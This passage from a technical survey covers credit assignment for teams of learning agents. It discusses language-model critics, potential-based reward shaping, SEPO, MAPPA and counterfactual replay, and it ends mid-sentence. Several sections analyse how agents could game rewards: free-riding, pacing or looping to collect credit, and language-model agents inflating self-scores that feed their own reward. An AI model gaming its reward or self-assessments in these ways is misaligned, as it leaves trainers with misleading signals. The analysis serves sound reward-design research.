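This partly answers the question Zhang raised about every credit score, which is what the critic should compare an agent's behaviour with. Under the instruction, the planner's credit is the 0.3 that a plan adds when the solver is competent, not the 0.2 it adds when the solver is idle. The difference reward depends on what the teammates actually did, so it can differ from the critic's score early in training, when teammates are at their worst.

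The assumption causes problems if the partner never improves. In Foraging, Alice may earn reward for walking to an apple that needs two agents, and then wait there for Bob, who doesn't come. She also has little incentive to learn what to do when a partner breaks down, which matters if the finished team must handle failures.

A second problem comes from the scoring network. The critic receives Alice's action, but $\sigma_i$ takes only her observations as input. Suppose Bob delivers a segment while Alice paces up and down in view of him. The critic may well judge that Alice's pacing didn't help. But the network has learned from all the other pairs to score observations higher when they contain a delivered segment, and Alice's observation now contains one. Her score rises, so she is rewarded for Bob's work.

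LCA partly addresses this by giving an agent zero reward whenever it stands still. Alice then gets nothing from Bob's delivery if she is idle, but she can still free-ride by pacing.

Unlike LCA, *MARS-RA* (2026) directly compares how much agents contributed, using a model that reads both images and text to judge them two at a time. A rank-aggregation step turns the wins and losses into a credit for each agent. The method then uses a potential function to turn these credits into rewards, as LCA does with its scores.

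### What repeated questions can and cannot repair

*Speaking the Language of Teamwork* tests whether repeating queries about the same pair helps when some rankings are wrong. The researchers made 70% or 80% of the rankings correct, then trained agents with one query per pair and with four, in three environments with three random seeds each. They conclude that learning from several queries reduces the impact of ranking errors.

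The calculation below shows why it should. It gives the outcomes for four answers about the same pair, assuming each answer is right with a fixed probability, independently of the others.

| Answers right out of four | Fitted gap | Chance if 70% are right | Chance if 80% are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | large, correct direction | 24% | 41% |
| 3 | 1.10, correct direction | 41% | 41% |
| 2 | 0 | 26% | 15% |
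| 1 | 1.10, wrong direction | 8% | 3% |
| 0 | large, wrong direction | 0.8% | 0.2% |

At 70% accuracy, one query gives a reward in the wrong direction 30% of the time, and four queries do so about 8% of the time. The share of pairs with a reward in the right direction falls slightly, from 70% to 65%. Most of the gain comes from mistakes turning into zeros, and agents can learn more easily from a reward that is often zero than from one that is often wrong.

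In earlier work, Lin and colleagues took correct rankings for a grid world with two locked doors, corrupted them to between 60% and 90% accuracy, and simulated 1 to 10 queries. Even at 60%, ten queries raised the average return from 0 to almost the best possible. By the same calculation as in the table, a majority of ten answers at that accuracy would be wrong for about 17% of pairs, compared with 40% for a single answer.

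Three seeds is a small number for reinforcement learning, where results often vary a lot between runs. A more serious limitation is that both experiments created errors by adding random mistakes to correct rankings. Random mistakes tend to disagree with one another, so asking the critic the same question several times can filter them out. A real critic makes some of its mistakes because it has misunderstood the task, and it repeats those mistakes every time it is asked. Four identical wrong answers have the same effect on the scoring network as four identical right ones, so repetition leaves consistent errors in place and the method gives them its largest rewards.

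*Speaking the Language of Teamwork* includes a more realistic test that queries a quantised copy of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, twice per pair. Quantising stores a model's weights at lower precision, so it runs on cheaper hardware but makes more mistakes. The two answers either agree or cancel out, leaving the pair with no reward. If the answers were independent and each right 80% of the time, 64% of pairs would get a correct reward, 32% none and 4% a wrong one. But the errors in this test come from the model itself and may not be independent, so the real split depends on how often it gives the same wrong answer twice.

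Lin and colleagues ran into what looks like a consistent error in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that should move forward without falling. Their prompt asked the critic to compare the robot's speed in two consecutive states. With two weaker models, Mixtral and Llama-3 8B, as critics, agents that trained on changes in score did worse than agents that received the score itself. The researchers hypothesise that this happened because the prompt led these models to favour going faster over simply going forward. If they are right, more queries would not have corrected the critic's preference for speed.

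Checking for this kind of error requires an independent answer to compare with. In grid worlds, a program can easily compute which state is nearer the goal, but teams with longer and vaguer tasks don't have such an answer. *Improving LLM Collaboration via Multi-Agent Preference Learning* (2026), which trains teams of language models from preferences, argues that rewards estimated for individual agents and turns are often inaccurate and that collecting a preference for each one is impractical.

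### The theorem on potential-based shaping

LCA's abstract describes its reward as "potential-based". The term comes from a 1999 theorem by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell, which shows that adding a potential-based reward to the original reward doesn't change which policies are optimal.

Researchers often add hints to a sparse reward to speed up learning, and this is called reward shaping. Hints can backfire. In a well-known case from 1998, an agent learning to ride a bicycle to a goal got a bonus for progress and learned to ride in circles, collecting the bonus again and again. Ng, Harada and Russell found a form of hint that cannot do this. Choose any function $\Phi$ that gives each state a number, its potential, and add to the ordinary reward

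$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $s$ and $s'$ are the states before and after the action and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, the number just below 1 by which the learner multiplies rewards for each step of delay. The best policies with the hint are then exactly the best policies without it, however foolish $\Phi$ may be.

The proof is a sum. Over a run of $T$ steps, each potential that one step adds is subtracted by the next, and what remains is

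$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The starting state does not depend on what the agent does. If the last term is zero, every policy therefore gets the same total from the hints, and the hints cannot change which policy is best. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) corrects a common misstatement by pointing out that individual steps around a loop can still earn positive hints. The theorem guarantees only that no policy can raise its total by looping.

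When runs never end, the last term vanishes because $\gamma^T$ shrinks to zero. When runs do end, the designer must set the potential of every final state to zero. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that this is because shaping subtracts each state's potential on the next step, and a final state has no next step. The theorem's converse is that, if the designer knows nothing about the task, no other kind of hint based on transitions is safe in general, apart from rescaling the reward.

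With several agents, "the best policy" is no longer well defined, because what is best for Alice depends on Bob. In *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* (2011), Devlin and Kudenko proved the corresponding result for Nash equilibria, the combinations of policies in which no agent can gain by changing its own policy alone. They showed that adding potential-based rewards to any number of agents leaves the set of equilibria unchanged. The proof holds the other agents fixed and applies the same sum to one agent at a time. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) gives each agent its own potential, as LCA does, and also proves the converse of their result.

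The guarantee is weaker than it sounds, since a game can have several equilibria and hints affect which one the agents find. Devlin and Kudenko showed this in a small game. The first agent chooses between a safe route worth 9 and a risky one, on which both agents must then pick the same action. A match pays 10 and a mismatch costs 10. They ran each condition 100 times:

- Without hints, the agents settled on the matching action 72% of the time.
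- A potential that favoured matching raised this to 100%.
- A potential that favoured mismatching lowered it to 0%, but the agents then took the safe route, which is also an equilibrium. They never settled on mismatching.
- Ordinary bonuses of 10 for entering the risky branch and 30 for mismatching did make them mismatch. That path paid 10 + 30 − 10 = 30, against 20 for matching.

A language-model critic with poor judgment could do the same kind of damage. If its scores enter training as plain bonuses, the team can learn to fail deliberately because failing earns more reward. Using the scores as a proper potential limits the harm to slow learning or a stable but inferior way of working together.

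### Whether LCA meets the conditions

Some of the conditions are not a problem for LCA. It scores what an agent observes rather than the full state of the world, but Devlin and Kudenko argue that their proof also holds for observations. Each agent can also have its own scoring function.

LCA omits the discount factor. It uses its score as the potential and gives a reward of $\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, where the theorem requires $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) calculates the difference as $(1-\gamma)\Phi(s')$ per step. With the discount of 0.99 that Lin and colleagues used, LCA adds 1% of the current score at every step to what the theorem allows. In theory this voids the guarantee, but it may matter little in practice. *SAT-MARL* (2020) used shaping without the discount for learners with a discount of 0.95, and found the effect negligible in the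 one scenario that tested it.

Leaving out the discount even has an advantage, because LCA's reward then stays the same when a constant is added to every score. Bradley-Terry rankings determine only the gaps between scores, so adding 100 to every score fits the data equally well. Doing so lowers the theorem's reward by 1 at every step before the last and by 100 at the last. These changes add up to the same total for every policy, so in theory they don't affect which policy is best, but the learning algorithm still has to handle rewards of that size.

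The team reward matters much more, because the theorem is about shaping rewards added to an existing reward, which defines the task. *Speaking the Language of Teamwork* gives each agent's reward as the change in score and never says that the team reward is added to it. The earlier paper by Lin and colleagues argues for reward functions that don't use rewards from the environment. If LCA does the same, the shaping has no original task to preserve.

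For example, suppose the score rises from 0 to 1, 2 and 3 as the team finishes its task in three steps, with a discount of 0.99. The theorem's reward is 0.99 on the first step, 0.98 on the second, and −2 on the last, because the potential of the final state is zero. The total, discounted to the start, is 0, which is also what an agent that never moves gets. Without a team reward, a reward that satisfied the theorem exactly would make all policies equally good, so agents could learn nothing from it.

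LCA's reward for the same run is 1 + 0.99 + 0.98, or about 2.97. The agents can learn from it because it breaks the conditions. It doesn't subtract the final score, so an agent's reward is mostly the score of the place where it ends up, with a small penalty for arriving late. Agents that train on this reward alone are therefore optimizing the critic's scores. Suppose the critic gives 4 to two robots holding segments beside the telescope and 3 to the finished telescope. The agents would learn to wait at the telescope instead of finishing it. With the team reward of 10 for finishing and proper shaping, the mistaken scores would cancel out of the total and finishing would remain the better policy.

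So LCA's reward is potential-based in form but doesn't carry the guarantee. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) makes the same distinction about its own rewards, which a language model writes without the discount correction. They carry no guarantee, and the paper doesn't call them potential-based shaping. Because LCA's reward is a difference in scores, it still has the benefits described earlier, such as that agents gain nothing by carrying a segment back and forth. Lin and colleagues nevertheless found a penalty for each step essential in their single-agent experiments, to keep agents from exploiting the reward.

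The rule about standing still weakens that protection against loops. Suppose Bob steps off a switch and back on, so that Alice's score falls from 2 to 1 and returns to 2. If Alice stands still on the first step, she loses nothing, and if she makes any move on the second, she gains 1. The pair can repeat this throughout the run, earning Alice about 1 per round without making progress. The reward now depends on her action as well as on what she observed, and the original theorem doesn't cover that case. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) describes an extension with potentials that depend on actions, but the agent must then correct for the potential whenever it chooses an action. A simpler fix for LCA is to drop the rule and accept that idle agents are also rewarded when their scores rise.

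A designer can easily get the guarantee by keeping the team reward, adding $\gamma\sigma_i(o'_i) - \sigma_i(o_i)$ for each agent, and setting the score to zero when the run ends. *Vision-Based Generic Potential Function for Policy Alignment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a potential from a pretrained model in this way, on top of the environment's own reward. The scoring network also has to stay fixed during training, unless the designer uses Devlin and Kudenko's later result for potentials that change over time, in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2012). That result matters if researchers ask the critic for new rankings as the agents reach situations that the first sample missed.

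When the team reward is too rare to learn from, the designer may prefer to train on the critic's scores alone, and *ARMS* (2026) gives a condition under which that is safe. In a deterministic environment, two reward functions lead to the same equilibria if they rank all possible runs in the same order when the other agents' policies are held fixed. LCA does not prove that its scores meet this condition, but a researcher can look for violations by ranking recorded runs by each agent's total reward and again by the team's result. If an agent's total reward ranks a successful run below a failed one, and its teammates behaved the same way in both, training will push that agent toward the behavior that failed.

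## Judging teams whose members are language models

A language model on a team may act only once, and that action can be a message thousands of tokens long. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, train a team of two on mathematics problems. A Thinker writes out its reasoning, and a Solver reads the problem and the reasoning and gives the final answer. A critic would have only two actions to judge in each attempt, so it could read both closely. But every token of a message receives the same reward, so one wrong verdict would affect everything the agent wrote. In a 25-step Spaceworld run, a wrong score distorts the reward for only one of a robot's small moves.

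Messages also differ far more than moves do. Two messages about the same problem may not share a sentence, and a page of sound reasoning can hide one fatal error. A message's value also depends on who reads it. Li, Tian and colleagues point out that in some pairings the Solver did better alone than with the Thinker's help, so a message that looks careful can still lead the team to a wrong answer. Few methods assign credit to individual messages. Of the 84 hand-picked works up to May 2026 in Zhang's survey of language-model teams, 23 attach a reward or credit to agents, 5 to turns and only 2 to single messages.

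Teams of language models often work on tasks with a verifier, which checks the final result without relying on a judge's opinion, for example by matching it to a known answer or running tests. The critic then only has to divide credit for a result that a program has already established. Keeping that result in the reward also avoids the worst danger of training on a critic's scores alone, which is that agents might learn to earn high scores without finishing the task.

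### A verifier's reward with small adjustments

In SEPO (Self-Evaluated Credit for Policy Optimization), one of two methods that Li, Tian and colleagues propose, a verifier sets the reward and the agents' judgments only adjust it. The verifier checks the Solver's answer and returns $R_{\text{ver}}$, which is +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. Each agent then picks two scores from a few preset levels, a self score for its own work and a peer score for its teammate's.

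SEPO blends the two scores that each agent has received. Writing $p_1$ for scores that come from the Thinker and $p_2$ for scores that come from the Solver, the blended scores are

$$s_1 = \eta\, p_1^{\text{self}} + (1-\eta)\, p_2^{\text{peer}}, \qquad s_2 = \eta\, p_2^{\text{self}} + (1-\eta)\, p_1^{\text{peer}}$$

where $\eta$ sets how much an agent's opinion of itself counts. Each agent's weight is its share of the total, and an optional centring step subtracts the agent's average weight $\bar{w}_i$ over all attempts at the same problem:

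$$w_i = \frac{s_i}{s_1 + s_2 + \epsilon}, \qquad b_i = w_i - \bar{w}_i$$

The tiny constant $\epsilon$ only prevents division by zero. The agent's reward is then

$$r_i = \begin{cases} R_{\text{ver}} + \lambda_{\text{credit}}\, b_i & \text{if the answer is right} \\ R_{\text{ver}} - \lambda_{\text{blame}}\, b_i & \text{if the answer is wrong} \end{cases}$$

with both $\lambda$ values at 0.2 by default. Here is an example with $\eta = 0.5$ and an average weight of 0.5 for each agent:

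| | Thinker | Solver |
|---|---|---|
| Score from itself | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Score from its teammate | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Blended score | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Weight | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Weight minus average | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| Reward if the answer is right | 0.98 | 1.02 |
| Reward if the answer is wrong | −0.98 | −1.02 |

The judgments change these rewards by 0.02, while the verifier's two results differ by 2. Even the most extreme scores can change a reward by at most 0.2, so an agent receives at least 0.8 for a success and at most −0.8 for a failure. SEPO therefore never gives a failed run a higher reward than a successful one, whereas a critic with unrestricted scores could in Spaceworld. However, group normalisation can undo the 0.2 limit when every attempt in a group ends the same way.

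SEPO's two weights add up to 1, so after centring, whatever the adjustment gives the Solver it takes from the Thinker, and vice versa. Centring also means that each agent is compared only with its own other attempts at the same problem. If a Thinker writes an empty message in every attempt and gets a weight of 0.1 each time, its average is also 0.1. The adjustment is then zero, and the Thinker still gets the full +1 whenever the Solver succeeds alone. SEPO discourages free-riding only when the Thinker does some work in at least one attempt in the group, so that its idle attempts fall below its average.

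The sign of the adjustment flips when the team fails, so a high contribution score then increases an agent's penalty. This works if the score measures influence on the outcome, but not if it measures the quality of the work, which is an easy way to read "contribution". For example, if the Thinker makes an algebra mistake and the Solver follows it faithfully, both judges might give the Thinker 0.2 and the Solver 0.8 for quality. With average weights of 0.5, the Thinker then receives −0.94 and the Solver −1.06, so the agent that made the mistake is penalized less. The rubric has to measure how much each agent influenced the result, whether the team succeeded or failed. Li, Tian and colleagues say that SEPO depends on a well-calibrated rubric, but their table of training settings lists neither the rubric's levels nor the value of $\eta$ for SEPO.

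### When the judges are the agents

In SEPO, the Thinker and the Solver act as the judges, so strictly speaking there is no language-model critic. Their weights change with every update, and each agent's scores feed into its own reward, which gives it an incentive to inflate them. Li, Tian and colleagues claim no theoretical guarantee for the method and warn that such scores can be noisy or exploitable. In their single-run experiments, SEPO's accuracy was sometimes higher and sometimes lower than with a plain shared reward.

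Some evidence supports trusting the peer score more than the self score, and so using a small $\eta$. *Agents-as-Peers* (2026) studied 12 language-model agents that graded one another and found that peer scores tracked accuracy more closely than self scores did on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that can lead models to repeat common falsehoods. But visible identity, the order of presentation and the severity of the judge also changed the scores, and a Thinker has only one peer, so no other judge can offset that peer's biases. Centring removes part of the problem, because a Solver that is equally harsh in every attempt mostly shifts the average.

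*Self-Credit* (2026) keeps self-judgment but checks it against results. It trains a single agent on long searches. As the agent searches, it writes summaries that cite the turns it considers important, and these citations serve as credit. Training then compares the cited actions across successful and failed attempts at the same task and rescales their credit.

Replacing SEPO's judges with a separate critic would require almost no new mathematics. The critic's score for each agent would replace $s_1$ and $s_2$, $\eta$ would disappear, and the verifier would still set the reward. The critic's weights could stay fixed while the agents train, and its own reward would not depend on the scores. It could be a much stronger model than either agent. It could also read both messages after the attempt, whereas the Thinker writes first and needs a second call to see and judge the Solver's answer. But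 the designer would have to pay for the critic's calls and rely on one judge for every score.

Two methods for single agents already work roughly this way:

- *Enhancing LLM-based Search Agents via Contribution Weighted Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) trains an agent that searches in several rounds. An outside judge estimates what each round contributed, and training redistributes the attempt's advantage accordingly. It does this only for successful attempts, so a good round never attracts extra blame, but failed attempts don't show which round went wrong.
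- CriticSearch, as *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it, shows a critic with fixed weights the finished run and the reference answer, and converts its judgments into feedback on each turn.

### A coach that scores every action

For teams of language models, the closest match to LLM-MCA is MAPPA, which Li, Ren and Yan (2026) present in *Scaling Multiagent Systems with Process Rewards*. A separate model, called the coach, gives each action by each agent a score from 0 to 10, which is then converted to a reward between 0 and 1. Li, Ren and Yan found that whole-number scores up to 10 worked better than decimals between 0 and 1. They suspect this is because ratings out of 10 are common in the text that models learn from, so a score of 7 has a clearer meaning for the coach than 0.305.

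One team builds data-science pipelines. A Data Engineer prepares the data and saves it to files, a Modeler trains a model on those files, and an Analyst loads the model and writes the predictions. All three start as copies of Qwen3-4B, and each then trains its own weights on its own scores. The coach, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, reads each agent's role, the input it received, its action and the output of any code it ran.

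When agents pass files to each other, some blame is easy to place. If the Modeler reports that a file is missing, the coach should mark down the Data Engineer, who never saved it, and not the Modeler. The coach can spare the Modeler just by reading its error message. Marking down the Data Engineer is harder because the coach's listed inputs for an action don't include what happened afterwards, so it would have to notice from the Data Engineer's own code that the file was never saved. Li, Ren and Yan say that the coach needs room to process full transcripts, which would make the error easier to trace, but they also describe it as judging each action in isolation.

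MAPPA's coach can work with or without a verifier. Where labels exist, the pipeline computes measures such as accuracy or average error and gives them to the coach as text, but only when it scores the last agent's last action. The coach then interprets them and gives a single score. The reward therefore depends much less directly on verified results than in SEPO, where the verified result is a number in the formula that no judge can change. MAPPA's approach allows training on tasks that have no verifier, and it lets agents learn from a sensible step in a run that failed. It also lets the coach's preferences pass straight into the reward, and this coach scored some types of task consistently higher than others.

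MAPPA trains each action on the undiscounted sum of its own score and the scores that follow, normalised across all agents in the batch. If the sum runs over the whole run, an action's total depends heavily on its position. The data-science team takes up to 10 turns. If the coach scored every turn 0.5 in a 10-turn run, the first would total 5 and the last 0.5, around a mean of 2.75, so the first would get a positive advantage and the last a negative one despite their equal scores. By the argument about baselines, a shift that depends only on position averages out over training, but it adds noise to each update.

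Li, Ren and Yan chose this batch-wide normalisation over GRPO because GRPO compares attempts that start from the same input. A Modeler's input depends on what the Data Engineer has written, so two attempts at the same task rarely give the Modeler the same input.

Li, Ren and Yan also trained three-agent teams on competition mathematics. On 30 problems from the 2025 AIME, an American contest, the Qwen3-4B team improved from 49.2% to 66.7%, and a team of smaller 1.5B models improved from 24.2% to 29.2%. These figures compare the untrained team with the best checkpoint found by repeated testing during training, so they probably overstate the gains a little. The results show that a team can learn from a coach's scores, but measuring how much of the gain came from scoring each agent separately would require a comparison with the same team trained on one shared reward.

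### Turning verdicts into preferences

CollabUIAgents uses a critic's verdicts without treating them as reward amounts. In *Enhancing Language Multi-Agent Learning with Multi-Agent Credit Re-Assignment for Interactive Environment Generalization*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) train four agents, all based on the open model Qwen2 7B, to operate phone apps. Before each tap or swipe, the agents talk for three rounds, each proposing an action every round. A majority vote among the 12 proposals picks the action to carry out.

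The critic, OpenAI's GPT-4o, reads the task, the current screen, the history and all 12 proposals. It gives each proposal a score between 0 and 1, which the method rounds to 0 or 1. The critic doesn't see whether the team eventually completed the task, because He and colleagues want agents to learn from good actions in failed runs and want the lessons to carry over to new apps and websites.

For each approved proposal, an "adversarial agent" then writes a deliberately poor response to the same situation. Training uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of a preferred response, here the approved proposal, relative to a rejected one, here the poor response. Proposals that the critic turned down are not used in training.

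This design limits the damage from the critic's errors. If the critic rejects a good action, the agents lose one training example but learn nothing false. If it approves a mediocre action, the agents still learn to prefer it to something worse, as He and colleagues argue. However, the agents learn only that an action beats a deliberately bad one, so they get no direct training in choosing the better of two sensible actions.

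The ablations suggest that the pairing matters at least as much as the critic. They measure the share of tasks completed in AndroidWorld, the set of 116 phone tasks where the agents trained:

| Training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Four agents before team training | 21.4% |
| Fine-tuning on critic-approved actions only, no pairs | 23.2% |
| DPO on whole runs, no critic | 25.0% |
| Critic's verdicts with DPO pairs | 29.3% |

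Using the critic only to filter actions did worse than training on preferences without a critic. The full method beat that baseline by 4.3 points, or 5 tasks out of 116, and by 4.8 points on a set of unseen mobile tasks. The second result makes a real benefit more likely, but both margins are small.

These verdicts are credit only in a loose sense, because the critic checks whether each agent was right rather than whether the team needed it. Suppose that 9 of the 12 proposals choose the right button and 3 choose another. Removing any one agent removes only 3 votes, so the right button still wins and every agent's difference reward is zero. The critic would still approve all 9 correct proposals. Rewarding correctness is reasonable for agents that do the same job, but it would do little to stop an agent from repeating what its teammates have said.

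*LangMARL* trains no weights. Its critic gives written feedback instead of scores. One model call turns the feedback on each run into a suggested change to the agent's prompt, another merges the suggestions from several runs, and a final call rewrites the prompt. Because no number reaches a training algorithm, the problems of scale and normalisation don't arise, but the method also lacks a fixed term for the verified result, which SEPO has. After five rounds of rewriting, it scored 56.0% on a set of mathematics problems and 73.2% on a set of coding problems. The best competing prompt-rewriting methods, none of which assigns credit to individual agents, reached 53.8% and 70.1%.

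### Dividing one result among messages

Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025) make the most complete proposal for message-level credit in *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?*, but they describe the work as conceptual and leave all experiments for later. They treat successful and failed runs differently.

A successful run has a result $R$ between 0 and 1. The method first splits it among the agents by Shapley value, which it estimates by replaying the run with some agents replaced by a stand-in. A language-model judge then labels each message +1, 0 or −1, and the labels decide how an agent's Shapley value $\phi_i$ spreads over its $k_i$ messages:

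$$r_{i,t} = \phi_i\left(\frac{1}{k_i} + \lambda\,(s_{i,t} - \bar{s}_i)\right)$$

Here $s_{i,t}$ is the label of the message at step $t$, $\bar{s}_i$ is the agent's average label, and $\lambda$ is at most one half. The differences from the average sum to zero, so an agent's message rewards always sum to $\phi_i$. Suppose the solver in the planner and solver example, whose Shapley value was 0.55, wrote three messages with labels +1, 0 and −1. With $\lambda = 0.5$, they earn about 0.46, 0.18 and −0.09, which sum to 0.55. A wrong label can only move an agent's credit from one of its messages to another. Yang and colleagues count this as an advantage because judges of single steps are often unreliable.

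The agents' shares sum to $R$ only if a team entirely of stand-ins would score zero, as it does when the stand-in does nothing. Yang and colleagues also allow a frozen reference model as the stand-in, which may sometimes solve the task. If it succeeded 30% of the time, the shares for a fully successful run would sum to 0.7 on average.

A label of +1 means that a message pushed in the same direction as the agent's overall contribution, so if the agent hurt the team and has a negative $\phi_i$, +1 marks a harmful message. Suppose that $\phi_i$ is −0.3, $\lambda = 0.5$, and the agent wrote one harmful message and one helpful one. With the correct labels, +1 for the harmful message and −1 for the helpful one, the harmful message receives −0.3 and the helpful one 0. A judge that used +1 to mean good and −1 to mean bad would reverse the labels, and the helpful message would receive the whole penalty.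 SEPO has the same weakness in failed attempts, where a score for good work becomes a larger share of the blame.

When a run fails, $R$ is zero and there is nothing to divide, so Yang and colleagues look for the first error instead. A judge reads the run up to some point and decides whether it is still on track. A binary search starts in the middle and repeatedly halves the section that must contain the error, so a run of 16 messages takes about 4 checks instead of 16. The idea comes from OmegaPRM, a method for single-model reasoning that treats every step after the first error as invalid. Yang and colleagues reject that assumption because a later agent in a team may be trying to correct the error. A second judge therefore labels each later message by whether it steered the run back towards success.

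Binary search also reliably finds the first error only if a run that has gone off track stays off track. Suppose that in a run of 8 messages, message 2 contains an error, message 4 fixes it and message 6 introduces a new one that is never fixed. The search checks the run after message 4, finds it on track, ignores the earlier messages and ends at message 6. This may be the more useful answer, since message 6 caused the run to fail, but it isn't the first error. In other runs, the result could depend on where the checks fall.

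The error then becomes a preference pair instead of a negative reward. The pair holds the history up to the mistake, the harmful message and a better replacement. CollabUIAgents starts with a good action and has to produce a bad one, which is easy. This framework starts with the harmful message and has to find a good one, which can come from a corrected edit, a similar run that succeeded, or a fix written by a person or a language model. The framework does not require a check that the replacement would have made the run succeed.

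## Testing the critic's verdicts by replaying runs

A designer can check a critic's verdicts by replaying runs. The designer restarts the team just before a message, inserts a different message, and lets the other agents finish. If the team then succeeds more often, the new message was better, regardless of the critic's score. Before training starts, the designer can test a few hundred messages this way and see how well the critic's scores match the results.

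### How to run the test

The agents' weights stay fixed during the test, so every replay measures the same team. The designer records some runs, both successes and failures, and picks decision points in them, where one agent is about to write a message. These points are best picked at random or spread evenly over agents and positions, because testing only the moments that the critic rated as important would measure its accuracy only on those moments.

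At each decision point, the agent receives exactly the input it had in the recorded run and writes several alternative messages. The designer inserts each message and lets the team finish several times, because language models choose their words partly at random and the same message can lead to success in one continuation and failure in another. The average team reward over these continuations is the message's measured value. The critic then scores the same messages, and the designer compares the ranking by critic score with the ranking by measured value.

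The usual measure of agreement is Spearman's rank correlation. If there are no ties, it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of alternatives and $d$ is the difference between the two ranks of the same alternative. Identical orderings give 1, reversed orderings give −1, and unrelated orderings give 0 on average. Here is an invented example with four plans that a planner might have written:

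| Plan | Successes in 4 replays | Rank by replay | Critic's score | Rank by critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 7 | 2 |
| D | 0 | 4 | 2 | 4 |

The critic swapped B and C, so $\sum d^2 = 2$ and the rank correlation is 0.8. The designer then averages the correlations over all decision points. Only alternatives to the same message are compared, so that a plan doesn't look bad just because the problem is hard.

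If all four plans succeed in every replay, it makes sense to leave the point out, because there is no ordering to match. But if the replays separate the plans and the critic gives them all the same score, leaving the point out makes the critic look better than it is. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) compared two judge models with the true reward in a simulated landing task. The stronger judge gave 274 descriptions a score of 0 and 731 a score of 9, so about half of the pairs it should have separated were ties. When the same model ranked a group of descriptions instead, it almost never tied. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) proves that, in training, a judge that gives every attempt in a group the same score adds no information about which attempt was better. A fair test therefore counts the critic's ties as a correlation of zero, or at least reports how many there were.

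A critic that reads the finished run, including its result, needs a completed run for each alternative. If it simply gives high scores to runs that succeeded, it will agree with the replays without having judged anything. The designer should show it runs that are not among the measured continuations, and check whether it predicts the ordering better than the results of those runs do on their own.

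### The condition for an exact replay

*The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) turned this experiment into a method called C3, short for credit assignment by counterfactual continuation. C3's measurements can replace a critic as the training signal or serve as the reference for testing one. C3 is the only work in Zhang's survey of language-model teams that explicitly estimates the value of a single message by comparing it with alternatives.

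A replay is exact only if the record contains everything that can affect the rest of the run. Chen and colleagues call the record a trace and describe this condition as "the trace is the state". Let $h$ be the record up to the decision point, $S$ the complete state of the system at that moment, including anything unrecorded, and $a$ the inserted message. The condition is

$$P(\text{rest of run}, R \mid \text{insert } a,\ h) = P(\text{rest of run}, R \mid \text{insert } a,\ S)$$

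for every message $a$ that the designer wants to test. The agents may still behave randomly, since both sides are probabilities. The equation only requires that someone who knew the full state could not predict the outcome better than someone who had read the record.

In Chen and colleagues' main experiment, a Reasoner writes a plan for a mathematics problem and an Actor writes the solution. A program builds each agent's input by pasting the problem and the earlier messages into a fixed template, so the record contains the whole input and the condition holds automatically. The condition would fail if the Actor kept private notes outside the record. Restarting the run would then lose or alter the notes, so the replays would measure a slightly different team.

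"Exact" here means that the method runs the alternative instead of predicting its value. The average over a few continuations is still noisy.

### The estimate and its noise

Suppose that C3 samples $n$ alternatives at a decision point and runs $c$ continuations of each. The measured value of alternative $j$ and its credit are

$$\hat{Q}_j = \frac{1}{c}\sum_{m=1}^{c} R_{j,m}, \qquad \hat{A}_j = \hat{Q}_j - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{k\neq j}\hat{Q}_k$$

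where $R_{j,m}$ is the team reward from continuation $m$. If the alternatives have different numbers of continuations, the average over the others weights each one accordingly. In the table above, the measured values are 1, 0.75, 0.25 and 0. Plan A's credit is 1 minus the average of the other three, which is 1 − 0.33 = 0.67. B gets 0.33, C gets −0.33 and D gets −0.67.

The credit is a difference between alternatives to the same message, so anything the alternatives share, such as the difficulty of the problem, cancels out. Chen and colleagues leave each message out of its own comparison so that a good message does not raise the baseline it is compared with. Including it would shrink every credit in this example by a quarter without changing their order.

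The noise formula follows from the two terms in the credit. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of the team reward across continuations of the same message. An average of $c$ continuations has variance $\sigma^2/c$, and the average over the other $n-1$ alternatives has variance $\sigma^2/((n-1)c)$. The continuations are independent, so the variances add. Writing $B = nc$ for the total number of continuations at the decision point gives

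$$\text{Var}(\hat{A}_j) = \frac{\sigma^2}{c} + \frac{\sigma^2}{(n-1)c} = \frac{\sigma^2 n^2}{B(n-1)}$$

With four alternatives, four continuations each and $\sigma^2 = 0.25$, the variance is 0.25 × 16 / (16 × 3) = 0.083. The standard deviation is therefore 0.29, which is large compared with the credits in the example. The replays are good evidence that plan A beats plan D, but they aren't enough to tell whether A beats B.

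A reward of 0 or 1 has its highest variance, 0.25, when a continuation succeeds half the time. In Chen and colleagues' two-agent team, $\sigma^2$ is about 0.09, which reduces the variance of each credit to about 0.031. They compared the formula with the observed noise for six team designs with 2 to 10 decision points, and the ratio of observed to predicted variance stayed between 0.90 and 1.07.

For a fixed number of continuations, the formula gives the lowest variance with two alternatives. With sixteen continuations, the variance is 0.0625 for two alternatives, 0.083 for four and 0.143 for eight. But two alternatives allow only one pairwise comparison, while four allow six, so the least noisy design is not the most informative test of a critic's ordering.

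The number of agents does not appear in the formula, but it would be wrong to conclude that large teams are as easy to measure as small ones. Chen and colleagues split each set of four continuations into two halves and checked how well the halves agreed on the ordering of the first agent's messages:

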